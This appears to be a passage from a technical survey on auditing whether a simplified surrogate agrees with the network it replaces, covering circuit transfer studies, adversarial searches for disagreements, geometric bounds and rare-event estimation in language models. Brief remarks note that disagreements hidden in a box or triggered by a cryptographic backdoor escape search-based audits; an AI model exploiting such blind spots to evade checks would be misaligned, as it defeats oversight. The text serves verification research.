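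According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), reweighting old data from P can give the error rate under Q if P covers the inputs in Q and the labels for a given input have not changed. When the "label" is whether f and g agree, the second condition holds for fixed deterministic models, because the same input always gives the same result. That condition can fail if someone updates either model, or if a model's output also depends on something the tester did not record, such as hidden instructions. For example, a company that retrains the network behind an online service can invalidate an audit of the network's surrogate even if the inputs stay the same.

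Fresh inputs also reflect Q only as it was when the tester drew them. Suppose an operator runs the network alongside the surrogate on one input in 20, and a change in Q suddenly raises the disagreement rate to 1%. The operator will see the first disagreement after about 100 comparisons on average. By then the surrogate will have handled about 2,000 inputs and differed from the network on about 20 of them.

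An operator could instead use the surrogate only on familiar inputs. Vakhshouri flagged new cases if the five copies made conflicting predictions or the input was far from the training data. Sending the flagged cases, 22.7% of the new cases, to the simulator raised the intervals' success rate on the rest to 92.5%. An operator could likewise send unfamiliar inputs to the original network, but would then have to run it more often.

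### Simplified attention on unfamiliar brackets

Transfer rules describe the worst effect a shift could have. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) report an early test of the actual effect on surrogates in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested at most ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

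The network's second attention layer computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to, and it attends most where the key matches the query. Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. One kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most, and the other replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. They put the simplified vectors back into the network to make a surrogate, then compared its predictions with those of the original.

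On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, four dimensions were enough for the simplified network to agree with the original almost 100% of the time. On unseen patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. On strings nested deeper than ten, the original got about 75% of closing brackets right. A simplified version with eight dimensions failed on some strings of depth 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

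In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to the best-matching position instead of spreading its attention. This surrogate stayed close to the original on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone studying it would have overestimated how well the network handles deep nesting, the opposite of the error they would have made by studying the reduced vectors.

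The researchers' explanation is that the reduced vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones. The coarse features are enough on familiar strings. The simplification might do better if it were fitted to a wider range of strings, but it could still drop a feature that varies little and matters only in rare cases.

No transfer rule could have given a useful limit for the deeper strings, since the training distribution gave them zero probability.

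Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. When the models were trained on Java, their simplified versions agreed with them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

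### Circuits across versions of one task

Researchers usually find a circuit with one set of prompts and present it as the explanation of a whole task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether such circuits carry over to other versions of the same task. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, adding numbers, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads what each of several boxes contains and then names the contents of one.

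They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the subject matter. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, then tested it on 200 others. They then took pairs of variants that differed in one respect and ran each circuit on the other variant's test prompts. They measured the results with the normalised faithfulness score described earlier, which is an average and cannot be converted into a disagreement rate.

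A circuit could score lower on the other variant just because of which 200 prompts are in the test set. To allow for this, Rai and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples of 200 prompts, with replacement, from the variant's 200 test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They did this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. The median noise floor across variants was 5.6 percentage points, and the highest was 21.9.

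A transfer failed if the imported circuit scored below the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' noise floors. The researchers excluded one pair because its noise floor was about 122 points. In that case, the model scored almost the same with every component replaced as it did intact, so the faithfulness formula divided by nearly zero.

| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
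| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one of the larger drops, a circuit in Qwen2.5 for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. Transfer weakened gradually as the distance between the two positions grew.

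Of the 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 100 failed. If every circuit had really transferred, noise in the test prompts would probably have produced about seven failures. But the floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation in the search for circuits, which can return a different circuit from a new batch of the same kind of prompt. This variation may explain some of the 100 failures, and a second search on 600 new prompts for each variant would have shown how many.

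Other evidence suggests that wording matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small, where the task was to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. According to the paper, people can phrase a task in endless ways, so it is doubtful that anyone can find a circuit that covers all of them.

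### Surrogates that held up

Some surrogates still work when the inputs change. In the study by Rai and colleagues, circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants. These variants differed only in the length of the repeated phrase, and one copying rule probably handles them all. This task also had the narrowest range of variants, which made the test easier. In some cases of one-way transfer, the circuit for the harder version also worked on the easier one. In Llama, for example, a circuit found on one group of prompts that add three numbers also worked on prompts that add two, but a circuit found on the two-number prompts didn't work on the three-number ones.

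The range of prompts used to build a circuit also mattered. Llama's circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and its circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size that Rai and colleagues built from an equal mix of both scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Most of its connections came from one or the other of the separate circuits, so it seems to have combined two mechanisms rather than found a common one. That makes it less useful for explaining the model, but doesn't matter if the goal is a surrogate that works on both kinds of prompt. With a cruder search method, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

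In Friedman and colleagues' experiments, the surrogate that attended to a single position still matched the model on unseen patterns where the other surrogates did not. It was simplified by a fixed rule, while the others were simplified using a sample of training strings. The code models also showed no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. The researchers suggest that in real code, unlike random bracket strings, nearby text often indicates which bracket comes next.

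In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to make circuits depend less on the particular examples used to find them. They repeated the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and kept only the components that it selected almost every time. In their image experiments, this guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that those components would still be kept if any one example were added, removed or replaced. The circuits also did well on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, their accuracy was 94%, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits.

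However, the ImageNet-A result is evidence against fidelity. The full network classified only 7% of those photographs correctly, so the circuits and the network must have disagreed on at least 87% of them. The circuits' accuracy also overstates how well they classify, because each circuit represents one class and was tested only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

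The language results are better evidence. On shifted prompts for the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small was right 98% of the time and the stable circuit about 100%, so they disagreed on at most about 2% of prompts. But the circuit kept nearly half of the model's connections, and the researchers picked the size that gave the highest accuracy on those prompts.

Some failures may be predictable from the network's internals. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English and 6.8% in Italian. Models whose circuits for English and digit sums overlapped more did better in English (correlation 0.75). On individual problems, a model that made little use of its digit circuit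 almost always got the answer wrong, while one that used it heavily was right more often but still made many mistakes.

These results concern how well the network performs on a new format, not whether a surrogate matches it there. But a tester can measure how much the network uses a known circuit without knowing the correct answers, so they could do this on inputs from Q before relying on a surrogate built from that circuit. Low use would be a reason to expect disagreement, but even if use were high, the tester would still need to measure the disagreement rate under Q.

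## What search can find in a small disagreement set

The transfer rules work only if something limits how much more common an input can become than it is under D. There may be no such limit when people or programs choose their inputs. In the running example, the disagreement set E has a probability of at most 0.03% under D, but how much protection this gives depends on how hard someone searches for inputs in E.

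### Many uses and selected inputs

A small disagreement rate can matter when a surrogate handles many inputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If a surrogate handled 2.5 billion inputs drawn from D each day, the bound would allow 750,000 disagreements a day. The true number may be zero, but even a disagreement rate of one in a million, which the audit would almost always miss, would mean 2,500 disagreements a day.

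By the rule of three, a tester needs 3N test inputs with no disagreements to certify that N uses will produce fewer than one disagreement on average. The tester would have to run the network three times as often as the surrogate will ever run, which defeats the purpose of a surrogate meant to save computing time.

Selection raises the rate itself. Suppose f is a slow network that estimates the strength of a bridge design, g is a fast surrogate, and E contains the designs on which their estimates differ by more than a tolerance. An engineer draws n random designs, scores them all with g and builds the one with the highest score. If g overrates the designs in E by enough to put them ahead of all the others, the winner lies in E whenever any of the n designs does. The probability of that is

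1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np,

and no way of choosing among n independent draws can make it higher. With p at 0.03%, the figures are as follows.

| Designs drawn (n) | Highest chance that the winner lies in E | np |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 95% | above 100% |

The last row is the audit's calculation in reverse. An engineer who draws as many designs as the audit had inputs will almost always draw at least one from E.

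If g underrates the designs in E, the engineer will rarely build one of them. But if g overrates some and underrates others, choosing the highest score favours the overrated ones. The engineer can guard against this by running f on the highest-scoring design, which adds only one run of the network for every n runs of the surrogate.

### Inputs found by directed search

A directed search changes an input step by step in whatever direction increases the difference between the two models, so it can find disagreements that sampling from D would rarely produce. Someone who finds a single input in E can submit it every time, which makes the disagreement rate in use 100%. This is possible for any nonempty E, however improbable it is under D, so the audit gives no useful bound on the disagreement rate when someone is choosing inputs this way.

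Researchers have built such searches for pairs of models. In *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020), Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues repeatedly perturb an input to increase the difference between two networks' predictions, using only the networks' outputs. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) searches for images that a compressed network labels differently from the original, even when the two have similar accuracy.

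An artificial task allows a clear comparison between searching and sampling. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point came from, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A one-line program can always answer correctly by measuring the point's distance from the centre. If that program is the surrogate, it disagrees with the network on exactly the points the network misclassifies.

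The trained network made no errors on 20 million random points, which puts the disagreement rate below 1.5 in ten million with 95% confidence. Gilmer and colleagues then found errors by starting from random points and using the network's gradients to move, for up to 1,000 steps, in the direction that made the right answer less likely. They kept every point on its original sphere, so every error they found was an input that D can produce. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

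A simpler network shows how such errors escape a random sample. Up to a rotation of the input, it calculates

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀²

and answers "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. This is right for every point on both spheres exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million random ones, but 325 of its coefficients were outside that range. (A figure in the same paper gives 394.) A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the total depends on the average coefficient, which was about right. A point that lies entirely on one axis depends on one coefficient alone. If that coefficient is above 1, the point at distance 1 along its axis is an error, and anyone who reads the weights can write it down without searching.

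Gilmer and colleagues estimated this network's error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. The estimate is rough because it uses a bell-curve approximation very far from the average, where such approximations are least reliable. When trained on unlimited data, the same kind of network ended with all its coefficients in the range that guarantees no errors on either sphere.

### How close a rare set can be

The short distances in this experiment have a geometric explanation, which is easiest to state for a Gaussian distribution. Let every coordinate of an input be an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write Φ(t) for the probability that one such variable is below t, and d(x, E) for the straight-line distance from x to the nearest point of E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give it in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of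 Test Error in Noise*, is

Pr[d(x, E) ≤ t] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t),

where p is the probability of E and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The inequality holds for a set of any shape and in any number of dimensions.

If E has probability p = 0.03%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is −3.43, and the right-hand side at t = 3.43 is Φ(0), or one half. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within 3.43 standard deviations of E, and at least 95% lie within 5.1.

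That distance is short in high dimensions. An input with 784 coordinates typically lies √784 = 28 standard deviations from the mean, and two random inputs typically lie about 40 standard deviations apart. So half of all inputs are more than ten times closer to E than to another typical input.

Among all sets with a given probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the fewest inputs within any given distance of it. One example is the set E of all inputs whose first coordinate is above 3.43. A typical input has a first coordinate near 0, so a search that raises only this coordinate reaches E after a distance of about 3.43. A random step of length 28 spreads over all 784 coordinates and changes the first by only about 1, so random sampling almost never enters E.

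To keep half of all inputs at least a given distance away from E, its probability has to be extremely small:

| Distance from E to keep half of inputs at | Largest probability E can have | Clean audit inputs needed to certify it, 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.43 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |
| 4.75 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million |
| 6.0 | 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ |

A distance of 10 standard deviations would require a disagreement rate below about 10⁻²³. An audit making a million comparisons a second would take 12 billion years to certify such a rate.

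A rate that low is necessary but not sufficient, because a set with a far smaller probability can still be close to most inputs, for example if it consists of many tiny regions scattered among them.

The inequality also needs a lower limit on p, but a clean audit gives only an upper limit. E may be empty, leaving nothing to find. An audit that finds disagreements does give a lower limit. In the earlier example, with 50 disagreements among 10,000 inputs, the rate was at least 0.39% with 95% confidence. If D were Gaussian, at least half of all inputs would then lie within 2.7 standard deviations of a disagreement.

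Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on real classifiers by adding Gaussian noise to photographs. Real data are not Gaussian, but the noisy copies of a single photograph follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the original. The noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph were typically 31 units from the original, and a network gave 0.1% of them a particular wrong label. If the error set were a half-space, its nearest point would be 0.25 units from the original. A search found an error with that label 0.19 units away. Across five networks, the distances from noisy images to the nearest error found were close to the largest that the inequality allows.

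Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a similar inequality for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If all such images with 784 pixels were equally likely, at least half would lie within 1.4 units of any set containing 0.03% of them, while two random images would be about 11 units apart. But most of these images are random noise. Digits and photographs without added noise occupy a tiny part of the space, and the inequality may guarantee nothing for data this concentrated.

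Shafahi and colleagues also show that having more pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. Turning every pixel of an MNIST digit into a 2 × 2 block quadruples the number of dimensions, but it doubles both the distance needed to fool every possible classifier and the size of the image measured in the same units, so the relative distance is unchanged. In their tests, CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of pixels. They attribute at least part of this difference to the photographs' greater variety.

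Gilmer and colleagues tried the reverse on MNIST, looking for a set that is fairly common but far from most digits. They constructed one that contains 1% of digits and is an average of 6.6 units away from a digit. So the geometry of the data would allow a network with a 1% error rate to have errors that far away on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Its errors were much closer than the geometry requires, so training is a better explanation here.

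### Estimating rates too small to sample

A tester who cannot run billions of random inputs can still try to estimate a very low disagreement rate. Most of the research concerns rare outputs of a single model, but the same methods apply when the rare event is an input falling in E.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal distribution R, chosen to make disagreements common, and then corrects for not drawing from D. If P(x) is the probability of x under D, each disagreement found counts as P(x)/R(x) instead of 1, and the estimated disagreement rate under D is the total divided by the number of draws. Suppose each disagreement is 100,000 times as likely under R as under D, and 1,000 of 10,000 draws are disagreements. Each counts as 1/100,000, so the estimated rate is one in a million.

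The estimate is correct on average over all possible runs if R can produce every disagreement that D can, but a single run may still be badly wrong. Suppose the models disagree on Spanish reviews, which make up one in a million, and on Basque reviews, which make up ten in a million. The tester knows only about the Spanish reviews, and the resulting R produces a Basque review once in a billion draws. Almost every run of 10,000 draws then gives an estimate of about one in a million, which is 11 times too low. About one run in 100,000 includes a Basque review, which counts as 10,000 disagreements and raises the estimate to about 100%. These rare runs make the average correct. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

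Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to E, such as the gap between the two models' outputs. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where passing the last one means being in E,

Pr[x ∈ E] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)].

The tester starts with, say, 1,000 random inputs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The tester then varies the copies with small random changes, rejecting any change that takes an input below the lowest score kept. Each round reaches events about ten times rarer, so nine rounds reach events with a probability of about 10⁻⁹. The method depends on a score that rises gradually towards the disagreement set. For the hidden-box networks described earlier, the score is flat everywhere outside the box,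 so no round brings the inputs closer to it.

Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to a language model's answers to a fixed prompt. They pause many partly written answers, group them by the model's internal state, copy answers in sparse groups, and drop some from crowded ones. The copies share the weight of their group. The estimate is right on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes individual estimates less precise.

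Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare event without finding an example of it. The tester records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates the event's probability under that distribution.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early comparison of these approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model would rank a particular token first when given random token strings. There were eight kinds of strings, such as English words or fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and found the reference probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

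Their main extrapolation method split each recorded internal state into two parts and assumed that the parts were independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Two kinds of importance sampling did better than this method, and both extrapolation and importance sampling beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling fails when inputs that trigger the event are hard to find. For example, if a model computed SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

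*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026), a follow-up, found a different ranking. It used the same models, inputs and range of probabilities, and added a form of multilevel splitting that works on internal states. The importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Extrapolation tended to overestimate. Splitting estimates were closer to the true probabilities on average, but their errors varied more from token to token.

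Two differences probably explain most of the reversal. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the reference probabilities before scoring them, which corrected the estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates and also fixed a bug in the extrapolation code. Someone auditing a real surrogate has no reference probabilities, so the comparison of raw estimates is more relevant for an audit.

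The standard deviation of the methods' errors across tokens was between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the kind of input. At the upper end, errors of a factor of a thousand are common. The reference values for the rarest tokens are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, but this noise is much smaller than the methods' errors.

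Yang and colleagues report better accuracy on a different problem, estimating the chance that a model produces a rare output for a fixed prompt. They change the model's weights to make the output more common, sample from the changed model, and correct for the change with importance weights. For events with probability below 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate gave errors of at most 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) in 95% of runs, averaged over events. The sample count doesn't include the computation needed to find suitable model weights.

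These estimates are not certificates, because a certificate has to hold with a stated probability for any pair of models, whereas these methods have been accurate on events that researchers could check by other means. A method that uses only outputs and makes 65,536 queries cannot certify a disagreement rate below about 0.0015% with 95% confidence, by the limit of mε described earlier. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ from the same number of queries therefore depends on assumptions about the models.

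Parulekar and Liu measured how much one such assumption matters. Their splitting method assumes a shape for the distribution of internal states, including how often extreme values occur. On 12 tokens from the hardest kind of input, 92% of their estimates were at least a thousand times too low when they assumed a Gaussian distribution, but none were when they assumed that extreme values are fairly common. An ordinary sample contains few extreme values, so it is a poor guide to which assumption is right. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

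Importance sampling can produce a certificate if the tester limits the weights, for example by drawing half the inputs from D and half from a distribution aimed at likely disagreements. As with the mixed audits described earlier, n draws with no disagreements then certify a disagreement rate of at most 6/n. This bound is twice that of an ordinary audit of the same size, but the targeted half may find disagreements that the ordinary audit would miss.

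### What a failed search proves

Searches and random samples support different conclusions, depending on whether they find a disagreement:

| Result | "f and g agree everywhere" | Disagreement rate under D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample finds k disagreements in n inputs | false | bounded above and below |
| Random sample finds none | open | at most about 3/n |
| Search finds one | false | unknown |
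| Search finds none | open | no bound from the search steps |

A disagreement found by search proves that the surrogate and the network are not functionally equivalent, but it does not show how common disagreements are. Yang and colleagues make this point about red teaming, the practice of looking for prompts that make a model misbehave.

In the running example, a random sample would probably include a disagreement if the disagreement set had a probability above 0.03%, so finding none is evidence that the probability is lower. A failed search gives no such bound, because it shows only that this procedure, from these starting points and with this many steps, did not reach a disagreement.

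The starting points can still support a bound. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 fresh inputs from D, runs a search from each, and finds no disagreements. With 95% confidence, the search would succeed from at most 0.03% of starting points. If the search checks each starting point before moving, it succeeds immediately from any input in E, so the disagreement rate is also at most 0.03%. With 1,000 steps per search, the tester has run both models ten million times. Ten million random inputs with no disagreements would have given a bound of 0.00003%. Searching improves the chance of finding a nearby disagreement, but if neither method finds one, the bound from searching is a thousand times looser.

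Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks on spheres with fewer dimensions. Below 100 dimensions, their search eventually failed from all 100 starting points, but they warn that the networks may still make errors. By the same calculation, the search would succeed from at most 3% of starting points. A search with more steps or a different method might succeed from many more.

Failed searches have misled researchers. Shafahi and colleagues list defences against small, deliberate changes to images that seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack, including a group presented at one conference in 2018. Several of these had only made the network's gradients useless for guiding the standard search, so it stalled even though the errors remained. Ford and colleagues tested defences of this kind with Gaussian noise, which does not use gradients, and found no improvement over an undefended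 network. In these cases random inputs revealed a weakness that a directed search had missed, so a tester has reason to use both.

The strength of a failed search as evidence that the disagreement set E is empty depends on how likely the search was to find a disagreement if one existed. If that probability was 90%, failure reduces the odds that E is non-empty by a factor of ten. A search would almost certainly miss a disagreement confined to a hidden box or triggered by a cryptographic backdoor, so failure leaves the odds of such a disagreement almost unchanged.

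A tester can measure how reliably a search finds disagreements by planting some. They alter copies of the surrogate so that each gives wrong labels on a small known set of inputs, run the search on every copy, and count how often it succeeds. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted sets, the tester can place some trust in it, though only for disagreements that resemble the planted ones. If it finds none of the 50, its failure to find disagreements in the real surrogate is hardly evidence of agreement.
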